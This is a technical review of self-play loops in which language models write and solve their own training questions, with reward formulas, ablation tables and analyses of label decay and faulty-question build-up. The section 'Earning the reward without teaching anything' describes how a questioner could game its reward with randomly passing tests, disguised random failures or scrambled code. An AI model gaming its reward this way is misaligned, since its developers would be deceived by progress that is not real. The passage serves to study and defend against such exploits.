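R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model and trains them in turn. While the questioner trains, the solver stays fixed and answers each question ten times. The questioner's reward depends on self-consistency:

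reward = 1 − 2 × |self-consistency − 1/2|

The reward is 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree. A repetition penalty lowers the reward for questions that resemble others in the batch. The updated questioner then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers agree.

Self-consistency measures how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct, so a question the solver always fails can still pass this filter. If the solver splits evenly between two wrong answers, the questioner earns the full reward and the solver trains towards one of them.

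Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with a version in which the solver trained on questions from an untrained questioner. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Solver | No training | Untrained questioner | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

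Training the questioner helped every solver, but Qwen3-8B made about two thirds of its gain without that training. The average score on three general reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 26.3 to 31.2 for the 4B Qwen model and from 32.0 to 34.5 for the 8B model. Training the 4B model on human-labelled mathematics questions after R-Zero gave it 2.35 points more than training it on those questions alone.

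Removing the filter lowered the 4B model's average by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 in general reasoning, which supports some selection by difficulty. But the filter removes questions with either very high or very low agreement, and low agreement may mean that a question is hard or that it is faulty. The experiment can't separate the effects of removing easy, hard and faulty questions.

Absolute Zero uses one model in both roles and lets a Python program provide the answers. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, one of which the solver has to work out from the others. It might predict what the program prints, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program itself. For a well-formed task, the questioner's reward is:

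reward = 0 if the pass rate is 0 or 1; otherwise 1 − pass rate

This reward favours the hardest tasks that the solver solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. When the solver makes eight attempts at a task, the questioner receives a reward of 0.875 if one attempt succeeds and 0.5 if four do.

Two 7-billion-parameter models trained only on tasks about code gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. Models trained on ordinary programming tasks with reinforcement learning had gained only 0.65. The combined gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. These results show that the whole loop works, but not how much of the gain comes from the choice of difficulty.

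*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. The solver answers each mathematics question four times, and the questioner gets 1 if two or three answers agree and 0 if all four agree or all four differ. For programming, the questioner writes five tests along with each problem. It gets 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of the tests, and 0 otherwise.

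In programming, the solver's reward is the share of tests passed, so it can still learn from questions it always fails. Eight programs can all be wrong but pass different numbers of tests, which gives them different rewards. Partial credit needs reliable tests, though. If one of the questioner's five tests is wrong, a correct program passes only four and looks like a useful partial failure.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter solver | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces programming |
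|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Reward for correct format only | 82.6% | 55.3% | – |
| Questioner never updated | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Questioner updated every five steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

Most of the gain on equations came from learning the answer format. Updating the questioner added 1.4 to 4.8 points. The 4.8-point gain was on programming, where it amounts to about six of the 123 problems. Chen and colleagues also reported the best test accuracy from each run, which makes all the trained versions look somewhat better than they are.

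The questions get harder in the paper's printed examples. The questioner begins with 563 + 247 − 189 and by step 20 is writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver truncates 3.69 to 3 in the second question and answers 235, when the correct result is about 235.69. If most of its attempts did the same, the majority vote would have rewarded the mistake.

### Planting and repairing bugs

Answers are less clear-cut in real software than in arithmetic, but tests can check them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) train one model to plant bugs in existing software and repair them. Their system, SSR, starts from an early version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. It receives working copies of real codebases, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests.

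As questioner, the model explores the code and submits:

- a patch that breaks the code
- a patch that removes or weakens tests, so that the remaining ones don't reveal the bug
- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files
- a program that converts the test output into a list of passes and failures

The model is prompted either to delete substantial pieces of code or to undo selected changes from the project's history, and the project must still run afterward.

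Automatic checks then determine whether the bug is valid. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail once the bug is in place. Weakening the tests must make some of those failures disappear. The system also restores each changed file on its own. If no failing test passes again, that file isn't part of the bug, and the system rejects the submission.

As solver, the model receives the broken code and the missing test requirements. It earns +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 if not. The system restores the original test files before marking, so the solver can't pass by editing them. It also deletes the project's history so the solver can't look up the original code.

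The questioner gets −1 for an invalid bug. For a valid one, the reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of eight repair attempts that succeed:

reward = −a if s is 0 or 1; otherwise 1 − (1 + a) × s

Wei and colleagues set a to 0.8. A bug that the solver never repairs gets a reward of −0.8, one repaired in one of eight attempts gets 1 − 1.8/8 = 0.775, and one repaired in four of eight gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The next table compares the four reward rules as if each used eight attempts. R-Zero and Self-Questioning count the attempts that agree with the most common answer, so their count can never be zero.

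| Attempts counted as right | R-Zero | Self-Questioning, mathematics | Absolute Zero | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | – | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.575 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

SSR's rule gives the questioner the highest average reward for bugs that the solver repairs roughly a quarter of the time. Much harder bugs bring a lower reward because eight attempts often can't distinguish a small chance of repair from none. If the true solve rate is p, the average reward is 1 − 1.8 × (p + (1 − p)^8). This is about 0.37 at its peak and 0.09 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.05 it is −0.28, because all eight attempts fail on two thirds of such bugs. The paper gives a slightly lower target solve rate, around 0.2.

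SSR also presents the code left by a failed repair as a new bug, so even a bug that the solver never fixes can supply new training tasks. The original bug may require rebuilding a whole deleted file, whereas a failed repair looks more like the half-working code that programmers write by accident. SSR reuses failed repairs only once per bug, since further repetition would produce tasks too similar to existing ones. No published ablation removes this step, so its contribution is unknown.

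After training, the share of tasks the model solved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. These gains are well above the measurement error on SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues put at about two points. The model also stayed ahead of one trained on the same codebases with human-written issue descriptions and tests. The benchmark issues are written in ordinary language, which SSR never used to describe its bugs.

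In the ablations, training only on planting bugs made the model worse at solving issues, and training only on repairing a fixed collection of earlier bugs worked less well than the full loop. When simply prompted to plant bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes.

However, the results were almost as good when Wei and colleagues ignored the solve rate and set the reward to +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one. They suggest that a single noisy number doesn't help the questioner much in adjusting a bug. Bugs that are too easy or too hard may also waste computing time without harming the solver. In this system at least, checking validity and continuing to generate new bugs helped more than aiming for a particular difficulty.

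### Earning the reward without teaching anything

The solver may have nothing to learn from a question with an intermediate pass rate. Wei and colleagues describe ways a sufficiently capable questioner could exploit their reward, though they didn't observe any of them.

The simplest exploit is a test that passes at random one time in five. The solver's repairs then succeed about 20% of the time whatever the solver does, and the questioner earns close to its maximum reward indefinitely. Requiring the test to give the same result every time doesn't fully solve the problem, because the questioner could write a test that calculates a seemingly random result from the text of the repaired code, with an exception so that the original code always passes. If the questioner can't change the tests, it could hide the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the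 solver can't find it.

GRPO's groups would be mixed in all of these cases. Some attempts would get positive advantages and others negative ones, but the difference would come from luck. The variance formula measures how much rewards vary, not whether a better solver could reduce that variation.

A questioner could also write genuine tasks of only one kind. It might set multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improves. Or it could combine several familiar tasks and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each of five tasks right 72% of the time, independently, it gets all five right about 19% of the time. The pass rate looks ideal, but the solver practises very little that is new.

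To guard against this, Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large, varied collections of real material and keeping the questioner close to its original instructions. They advise against training the questioner for so long that it finds its best strategy. This differs from the usual practice in games such as chess, where more self-play generally produces a stronger player.

### Is middling difficulty best?

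Much of the theoretical case for online filtering, which selects questions by the solver's pass rate during training, comes from *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025). Huang and colleagues justify R-Zero's reward with a result from this line of work: the difference between the current solver and the best one that training could produce is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate and β is a constant that controls the training. This lower bound is largest when p is one half. It guarantees some room for improvement on middling questions, but it doesn't prove that harder ones offer less.

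*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim directly. Its system, VQS, trains a model to answer questions about images. The model first turns each image into a structured record, such as a list of objects or a table of the values in a chart. Fixed programs use the record to write a question and calculate its answer. The model then checks each fact behind the answer against the image, and VQS drops questions that a model can usually answer without seeing the image. Finally, VQS drops any question that the solver gets right in all eight attempts or in none.

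Heakl and colleagues divided their question templates into thirds by the untrained solver's accuracy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter solver on each third with an equal budget. The average score over ten benchmarks rose from 59.2 before training to 60.8 with the easy templates, 62.4 with the middle ones and 61.1 with the hard ones.

The middle third of templates did best, by 1.3 points, and hard templates did slightly better than easy ones. This comparison doesn't show whether to keep questions the solver always fails, because a hard template may still produce many questions that the solver sometimes gets right.

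Other experiments with the same system suggest that correct answers matter more than precise difficulty:

| Version of VQS | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Complete | 62.4 |
| Difficulty filter updated during training | 62.3 |
| No difficulty filter | 62.1 |
| Questions in random order | 61.3 |
| No fact-checking | 60.9 |
| No training for the part that reads images | 58.0 |

Removing the difficulty filter lowered the score by only 0.3 points, while removing the fact-checking lowered it by 1.5. Without fact-checking, 13.2% of the answers were wrong and the solver finished below its starting score. Updating the filter as the solver improved did not help in a single round, although this could matter more over longer training. Heakl and colleagues continued for three rounds, generating new questions each time and favouring those with a pass rate near one half, and the solver's gain grew from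 3.2 to 3.8 points.

*D²Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates both the questions and their difficulty in every round. It starts with about 7,000 real mathematics problems. The solver attempts each one 32 times, and the system selects those of medium difficulty. The questioner is given a selected problem with its solution and writes a new problem. It gets the full reward if the solver's self-consistency on the new problem falls within a target band, and less the further it falls outside. The band runs from 0.4 to 0.8. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are success or failure rates, but either way the band excludes problems that the solver always fails.

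The solver then trains on both the selected and the generated problems. The supply of suitable real problems soon runs low. The 4-billion-parameter solver used about 1,000 in the first round, 300 in the second and 100 in the third. These are the averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 47.2 |
| GRPO on 19,000 labelled problems | 49.3 | 52.7 |
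| D²Evo | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| D²Evo with real problems chosen at random | 49.2 | 53.1 |
| D²Evo without generated problems | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Medium real problems only, no questioner | 47.9 | 51.4 |

Choosing the real problems by difficulty added just over two points. The last row is less favourable to the theory, because training only on medium-difficulty real problems did worse than training on all 19,000. Selection alone didn't make up for having much less data. The complete system did better because it also generated new problems, though it had some help from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, which checked their answers.

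Zhang and colleagues also ran R-Zero's public code. The 4B model gained at most 3.3 points in their test, compared with the 7.4 that Huang and colleagues reported. The two teams also disagree about whether one model should play both roles. D²Evo scored 1.4 to 2.2 points lower when the roles were split between two models, but R-Zero did better with two. In R-Zero, sharing weights made the pseudo-labels less accurate. After the first round, 63% were correct with shared weights, compared with 71% with separate models. D²Evo's outside checks may have prevented this problem.

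### The case for easy questions

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* seems to recommend the opposite of training on failures. Its system, EasyRL, starts with 20,000 existing mathematics problems, rated for difficulty on a ten-point scale, instead of generating questions. The solver first trains with GRPO on 2,000 problems that are rated between 3 and 4.5 and come with correct answers. The other 18,000, rated between 5 and 10, come without answers.

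The solver then attempts each of the harder problems several times. If all its answers agree, EasyRL uses that answer as a pseudo-label. If they disagree slightly, the solver reconsiders them and chooses one. If they disagree more, EasyRL postpones the problem until a later round, when the solver may have become more reliable.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.6 to 37.1 after one round and to 40.3 after three. Ordinary GRPO with labels reached 35.7, and EMPO, which uses no labels, reached 38.5. The average score on science questions rose from 1.5 to 19.4.

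This is a good argument for spending scarce human labels on easy problems, but it doesn't show that easy problems are enough for training, because nine tenths of the collection is harder and EasyRL keeps adding those problems. A problem on which every answer agrees should also provide little signal under GRPO, so most of the learning may come from problems with slight disagreement, though the results don't separate the two groups.

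EasyRL and R-Zero make nearly opposite choices. R-Zero discards problems on which the solver's answers agree, since these leave little for GRPO to compare. EasyRL accepts those problems first, because their pseudo-labels are the most likely to be right. A system with trusted answers doesn't have to make this trade-off, because it can choose problems by their real pass rate, as VQS does.

### Replacing difficulty as the reward

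Pass rate and self-consistency are only proxies for improvement in the solver. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes this objection to R-Zero's reward in work on models that use tools to answer questions about images. Disagreement among answers indicates that the solver is confused, but not whether the question requires a tool or whether practising it would help the solver use one.

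The problem may also grow as training continues. In formal theorem proving, where a program checks every proof, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that the generated problems got worse when the questioner's reward depended only on the solver's performance. The paper says it found this decline because its training runs were unusually long, so shorter experiments may have missed it.

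An alternative is to reward the questioner when its questions improve the solver on a target set, as INFUSER does. A test that passes at random should earn nothing under such a reward, since practising on it wouldn't raise the target score. A question the solver always fails could earn a reward if the solver learned from a written answer, but not if it was trained with GRPO and got no signal. The designers still have to choose the target set, and a questioner that fits it too closely may not cover anything else.

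Ask-E instead rewards questions that exactly one of two solvers can answer. If each solver tries once and their pass rates are p and q, the chance that exactly one succeeds is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For equally good solvers, this becomes 2p(1 − p), which again peaks at p = 1/2 and can reward luck. But if one solver always fails and the other succeeds 95% of the time, the chance is 95%, and the second solver's success is evidence that the question has an answer. If the second solver writes out its solution, the first can learn from it by supervised fine-tuning.

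## What builds up when failures are carried from round to round?

Many loops keep a failure pool, a stock of failed questions to retest, train on again or show to the questioner in later rounds. A sound question leaves the pool once the solver learns to answer it, but a question with no determinate answer or a wrong reference answer stays, because getting better at the subject doesn't help the solver match the reference answer. Faulty questions can therefore come to dominate the pool even if only a few are added each round.

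Suppose each round adds 1,000 questions that the solver got wrong, 900 of them sound and 100 faulty, and the solver learns 60% of the pool's sound questions before the next round. Of the first 900 sound questions, 360 remain, and the second round brings the number of sound questions to 1,260. It levels off at 1,500, because 60% of 1,500 is 900, the number each round adds. The number of faulty questions keeps growing by 100 a round and matches the number of sound ones in round 15, although nine in ten of the questions entering the pool are still sound.

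If each round adds s sound and f faulty questions and the solver learns a share r of the sound ones, the sound stock levels off at s / r. The faulty stock catches up after about s / (r × f) rounds. Faster learning or a larger inflow of faulty questions makes this happen sooner. If the solver learns 90% a round instead of 60%, for example, it happens in round ten. The one-round calculation for a 90%-accurate solver gave 950 sound failures and 475 faulty ones, and at those rates the faulty questions would outnumber the sound ones by the fourth round.

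Under supervised fine-tuning, a faulty question can leave the pool if the solver memorises the wrong reference answer. The pool then looks cleaner, but the solver has learned a mistake.

### When the pool supplies the questioner's examples

The new questions also get worse if the questioner takes examples from the pool, because a variation on a faulty question often has the same fault.

Suppose a variation on a sound question has a 10% chance of being faulty and a variation on a faulty question has a 50% chance. Suppose also that the questioner picks its examples from the pool at random and that each round still adds 1,000 failures. The second round then adds 140 faulty questions instead of 100, and the seventh adds 284. By the seventh round, faulty questions outnumber sound ones, eight rounds earlier than before.

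| Round | Faulty share of the pool | Faulty share if the pool supplies the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 68% |
| 15 | 50% | 82% |

A questioner that favours the most persistent failures would do even worse, because it would pick mostly faulty questions. Of the 900 sound questions that enter the pool in one round, only nine remain after five rounds of training, alongside all 100 faulty ones. The separation is less clear in real pools, since some sound questions are much harder to learn than others, but a long record of failure is still a reason to suspect that a question is faulty.

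### R-Zero's questions over ten rounds

R-Zero writes new questions in every round and carries over only the weights of the questioner and solver, but that is enough for faults to build up. In *Questioning the Questions*, from October 2026, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, judge whether 200 questions from each round were valid. Before filtering, the valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, then rose to 49.0% by the tenth. After R-Zero's self-consistency filter, the fifth-round share was only 27.64%.

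The most common faults were contradictions (29% of the invalid questions), problems with no solution (27.5%) and ambiguity (24%). Another 14% lacked necessary information.

To test whether such questions harm the solver, Li and colleagues trained it on two matched sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first set, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The two runs scored similarly at first, then diverged. The untrained model averaged 46.17 over seven mathematics benchmarks. The final average was 46.54 after training on the original questions and 49.91 after training on the repaired ones, so leaving 40% of the questions invalid eliminated nearly all of the gain.

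This is good evidence that invalid questions matter, but they may either do damage or only take the place of useful questions. Training on the 766 valid questions alone would help show which. The solver also stayed slightly above its starting score, whereas R-Zero eventually fell far below it, so training once on invalid questions doesn't reproduce the whole decline.

R-Zero's questions also became repetitive. In a sample of 200 from the fifth round's training data, three types of exercise made up 59.5%. R-Zero penalises repetition by grouping questions with similar wording and subtracting each group's share of the batch from the reward. But questions of the same type can be worded differently, so this method split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type fills 30% of a batch, each of its questions would lose 0.3 if they formed one group, but only about 0.014 if they were split into 22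 equal groups.

### R-Quest's checks for validity and novelty

R-Quest, which Li and colleagues built in response, adds a check for each problem. The validity check depends on the solver, which first trains on 1,943 questions from R-Zero. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled each question valid or invalid and answered the valid ones. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer or for rejecting an invalid question, and 0 for a wrong answer. It loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, which discourages it from rejecting questions it can't solve.

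Once the loop starts, the solver examines each new question nine times. If more than half of its responses reject the question, the questioner's reward is ½ minus the share of rejections, so seven rejections give −0.28. If the question passes, the solver answers it ten more times, and the reward is the smaller of its self-consistency (the share of answers that agree) and 1 minus that share. When six answers agree, the reward is 0.4.

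That reward drops to zero if the question fails the novelty check. A frozen copy of the original model compares the question with eight others picked at random from the same batch, and the question fails if any of them is judged to be a variation on the same exercise. If a share p of the batch has the same type, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − p)^8, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. With sampling, a batch of 2,048 questions needs about 16,000 comparisons instead of the two million needed to compare every pair.

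The solver then trains on the surviving questions with pseudo-labels, as in R-Zero. A tenth of its training data comes from the labelled questions it started with. These are the best average scores over five rounds:

| Version | Mathematics | Programming | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.17 | 58.79 | 28.79 |
| R-Zero, neither check | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 |
| Novelty check only | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 |
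| Validity check only | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 |
| Both checks, validity judge frozen | 49.93 | 61.85 | 32.39 |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 |

Each check helps by itself. Freezing the validity judge lowered the mathematics score slightly below its level with the novelty check alone, so the judge seems to need to keep training as the loop runs. Doubling the number of novelty comparisons to 16 reduced repetition further but lowered the mathematics score, perhaps because it blocked harder versions of familiar exercises.

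The differences are much larger over ten rounds. R-Zero peaked in the third round and then fell to 34.60, which is 11.57 points below the untrained model. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.92, in the tenth round, 17.32 points ahead of R-Zero. R-Quest also collapsed late in the run without its validity check, but without its novelty check it declined only mildly and stayed above the untrained model.

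From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions valid. GPT-5.6-Sol had also supplied the labels that taught the solver what counts as invalid, so this figure, unlike the benchmark scores, partly reflects how well the solver learned GPT-5.6-Sol's standards.

The check that keeps invalid questions out of R-Quest probably also discards many valid ones. On 297 held-out questions, the tenth-round solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.93%, so it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. The rate may differ in the loop, where the solver takes a majority of nine responses.

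### How fast pseudo-labels decay

A valid question can still have a wrong pseudo-label. By the tenth round, R-Zero's majority answer was correct on only 2.06% of its valid questions, or about two of the nearly 100 in the sample. Even in R-Quest's stable loop, the majority answer was correct on only 54.69% of valid questions.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, measured the decline round by round. Their system uses one model to write questions, answer them and check the answers. The model answers each question 16 times, and the loop keeps questions on which the answers disagree moderately. It then presents each of the two most common answers to the model as a suspected mistake and asks for a new solution. If the two new solutions agree, their answer becomes the label. Otherwise the solver doesn't train on the question. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model and DeepSeek-R1's answers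 as the standard, these shares of the labels were correct:

| Round | Majority vote | AERO's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00% | 72.27% |
| 2 | 62.32% | 74.97% |
| 3 | 44.53% | 64.53% |
| 4 | 43.28% | 61.04% |
| 5 | 35.06% | 50.91% |

AERO's check slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Part of its lead may come from dropping questions on which the new solutions disagree, since those are probably among the hardest.

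The same model's average over nine benchmarks still rose from 45.7 to 48.5. It rose to 46.9 when a majority vote replaced the check. These are the best scores from five rounds, so a decline in later rounds would not appear in them, but they show that a solver can improve by training on data with many wrong labels.

Decline may also have causes other than wrong labels. AERO normally trains its questioner on data from the current round and its solver on answers from the previous round. When Gao and colleagues trained both on current data, the mathematics score fell below the untrained model's by the final rounds. They think the solver had mastered the questions by the time it trained on them.

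Label accuracy falls at different rates in other systems. Marvo, the visual agent from *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, trains only on questions where the questioner and solver agree on the answer. A stronger model judged 68.5% of the labels correct in the first round, 58.7% in the fifth and 43.6% in the eighth. Between the fifth and eighth rounds, scores fell on three of four benchmarks, one of them by less than a point. Requiring two models to agree does little to keep out wrong labels once both have come to make the same mistakes.

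*Learning What to Practice* reports a more controlled comparison using DiagEvo. Without DiagEvo's memory of weaknesses, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. A solver trained with the memory reached 72% on the fifth-round questions, and adding the rule about runner-up answers raised this to 75%. Because all three solvers answered the same questions, the differences come from their training.

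The source of the labels can matter more than the number of rounds. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compares labels that a model produces directly with labels composed from smaller pieces of a problem. On a task that involved finding routes through a grid, 99.1% of the composed labels were correct in the first round and 93.8% in the twelfth, while every direct label was wrong. On tasks that use Bash, a language for computer commands, the share of composed labels that were correct fell from 90.6% to 80.6% in three rounds.

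### Why wrong labels reinforce themselves

A majority vote magnifies the solver's tendencies. Suppose the solver always gives one of two answers to a question, and the loop takes nine votes. If the solver is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time, so the label is more accurate than a single attempt and training on it helps. At 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, so GRPO usually rewards the wrong answer. The solver then gives that answer more often, which makes it even more likely to win the next vote.

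The favourable case helps explain how solvers can improve with imperfect labels. *RISE* makes this argument for questions about images and adds that a question with a wrong label may still give the solver practice at useful steps, such as looking closely at the picture. It also warns that as wrong labels accumulate, they can limit or reverse the gains.

A loop that seeks out harder questions moves from the favourable case towards the unfavourable one. R-Zero reports the start of this shift. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, so the questions had become harder. Over those three rounds, the solver's accuracy on the first set rose from 59% to 61%, while the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63%.

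Harder questions can't fully explain the tenth round, though, because by then the solver scored lower than the untrained model on fixed benchmarks. Its mistakes had probably spread beyond the questions where it learned them. For example, a solver that earns rewards for skipping a check on one equation may skip it on others and give those questions wrong labels too.

The loop's own measurements can look like progress when the solver is settling on a wrong answer, because its self-consistency and rewards both rise. The problem may also show up late in outside tests. R-Zero's benchmark score, for example, rose for three rounds while the labels were getting worse.

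Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, found a similar delay in models trained repeatedly on their own text. Those experiments had no questioner or failure filter, but the training reinforced small biases in the same way. Zhang measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0 over two generations of training, then worsened to 208.0 by the tenth. The model's predictions had been narrowing onto fewer words since the first generation.

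### Testing the remedies

The stock-and-flow model gives a rough idea of how much different rules could help. In the table, the recheck never removes a sound question.

| Rule | Faulty share of the pool in round 15 |
|---|---|
| The whole pool supplies the questioner's examples | 82% |
| Only sound seeds supply examples | 50% |
| Seeds only, plus a recheck that removes a fifth of the faulty questions each round | 24% |
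| Seeds only, and every question leaves after three rounds of training | 18% |

Lee and colleagues found in LLM2LLM that expanding only the original seeds helped on GSM8K but made little difference on CaseHOLD. This rule doesn't remove faulty questions already in the pool.

**Capping attempts.** A loop could limit how many rounds it retries a failed question. None of the systems described here measured such a cap by itself, though SSR has a similar, untested limit on reusing failed repairs. In the model, a cap of three rounds removes all the faulty questions that reach it and loses only 6% of the sound ones. The real harm could be greater, because the sound questions that take longest to learn may be the most valuable. A loop could also stop showing old failures to the questioner while still retesting them occasionally, as VHG does.

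DiagEvo retires weaknesses that the solver has mastered, rather than individual questions. Allowing a weakness to become Mastered, and Active again if it returned, added 0.7 points in mathematics and 0.4 in general reasoning. The number of Active weaknesses fell from 188 in the second round to 117 in the fifth, which let the questioner concentrate on current problems. But this doesn't remove faulty questions, because a solver can't master a question that has no answer.

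**Rechecking labels and questions** has the strongest evidence. LoopTool's judge, AERO's check and DiagEvo's rule about runner-up answers each added roughly 1.4 to 1.7 points. Over ten rounds, R-Quest's training stayed stable with its validity check and collapsed without it. But a recheck needs to add something new, such as a different method or a stronger judge.

The timing of rechecks may matter too. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) varied the amount of training between relabellings of speech recordings. With 50 passes through the data each time, a 0-to-1 score for detecting emphasised words fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 in one test. Ten passes gave the most consistently accurate labels. None of the question-writing loops described here has been tested in a comparable way.

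R-Quest replays trusted data by mixing in its original labelled questions, but its ablations don't isolate their effect. Zhang measured the effect of replay directly, but with ordinary text. When real text made up 10% of GPT-2's training data, perplexity after ten generations was 29.7 instead of 208.0. In a smaller model, adjusting the mixture according to warning signs did slightly worse than using a fixed mixture with the same average. However, Zhang could choose that fixed mixture only after seeing the adaptive run.

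Recovery was harder after more generations. Brief training on 0.5% real text brought the smaller model's perplexity down to 63.9 when it started from the second generation, but only to 123.9 when it started from the eighth. With 10% real text and four times as much training, perplexity fell to about 40 from either generation.

It's unclear whether a 10% replay would help as much in a loop that writes its own questions. If half of the training questions are faulty, replacing a tenth of the set with trusted questions lowers the faulty share only to 45%. A large benefit would have to come from keeping the solver accurate, so that it produces better labels in the next round.

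### Loops that level off instead of collapsing

Some models learn from their own judgments over repeated rounds without getting worse. In *RemoteZero*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find places in aerial images that meet a described need, such as a landing area for an emergency evacuation. The model draws a box, and a frozen copy of the model from the previous round judges whether the cropped area fits the description. The reward is that judgment minus a penalty for very large boxes. An outside model provided judgments only for the initial training.

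Accuracy on test images rose in every round, from 63.19% in the first to 71.29% in the sixth, though the last round added only 0.52 points. When Yao and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of descriptions instead of keeping it fixed, accuracy kept improving substantially. The plateau therefore seems to come more from a shortage of new material than from accumulated errors.

RemoteZero, however, has no questioner and no failure pool. Its descriptions come from an existing dataset, so they can't become more faulty over time, and it judges new boxes in every round instead of storing old answers. Its judging task is also easier than its solving task. Before training, the model drew an acceptable box for 43.88% of descriptions but recognised a correct one 66.73% of the time. A majority vote in mathematics lacks this advantage because it only counts attempts at the original task.

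*Easy Samples Are All You Need* reports that EasyRL's pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds. EasyRL also uses existing problems, and it starts with correct answers to some of them. Both results suggest that a model can learn from its own labels for several rounds when the questions come from outside the training loop.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) is a closer comparison, because its loop writes its own questions to train models that search for information. After the second round, the 3-billion-parameter solver improved by 2.2%, while the 7-billion-parameter solver's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360. That is a plateau, but the run is too short to rule out a later decline. In R-Zero's original experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and a 4-billion-parameter model after three. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) suggests that plateaus can occur even without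 faulty questions, because once a loop has learned what it can from its own data, further training mostly teaches the model to reproduce what it already does.

R-Quest and J-Zero had the longest runs without a collapse, at ten rounds each. Both systems write their own questions and keep training the model that judges the results.

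## Does the training data narrow, and does the solver forget?

Training on failures can skew the training data in two ways. The questioner may come to generate only a few kinds of question that the solver reliably gets wrong, which makes the data repetitive. Even if the questioner keeps covering every topic, the failure filter discards most questions on topics the solver is good at. The solver then trains on a different mix of questions from the one it will get in use, and may lose skills it already had.

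### Why a questioner repeats itself

The basic reward scores each question separately, so it doesn't encourage variety. Once a questioner has found a dependable weakness, asking another question of the same kind earns more reward on average than searching for a new weakness, because most searches fail. Suppose the solver fails 80% of the questions of one kind, which make up 5% of the total, and 20% of all the others. If each new questioner simply imitates the questions the solver failed in the previous round, that kind grows to 17% of the questions after one round, then to 46%, 77% and 93% over the next three.

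In a real loop, the solver would learn to answer these questions and the reward would shrink. The questioner can then move to another weakness and return to the old one later. ReverseGen's falling novelty score and R-Zero's repetitive fifth round are earlier examples of narrowing. Reward isn't the only cause, since the model behind SSR made mostly one-line bugs when simply told to plant some.

### Rewarding neglected kinds of question

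*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measures the narrowing and tries to reverse it with a system named Prism. Prism uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Before training, it embeds about 12,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sorts them into 128 fixed clusters that roughly match topics such as number theory or probability. Prism then assigns each generated question to the nearest cluster and counts the questions in each cluster. The counts shrink by 1% per batch but carry over between rounds, whereas R-Zero's repetition penalty covers only the current batch.

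The questioner's reward combines difficulty with rarity:

rarity = exp(−count for this cluster / average count)

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × rarity)

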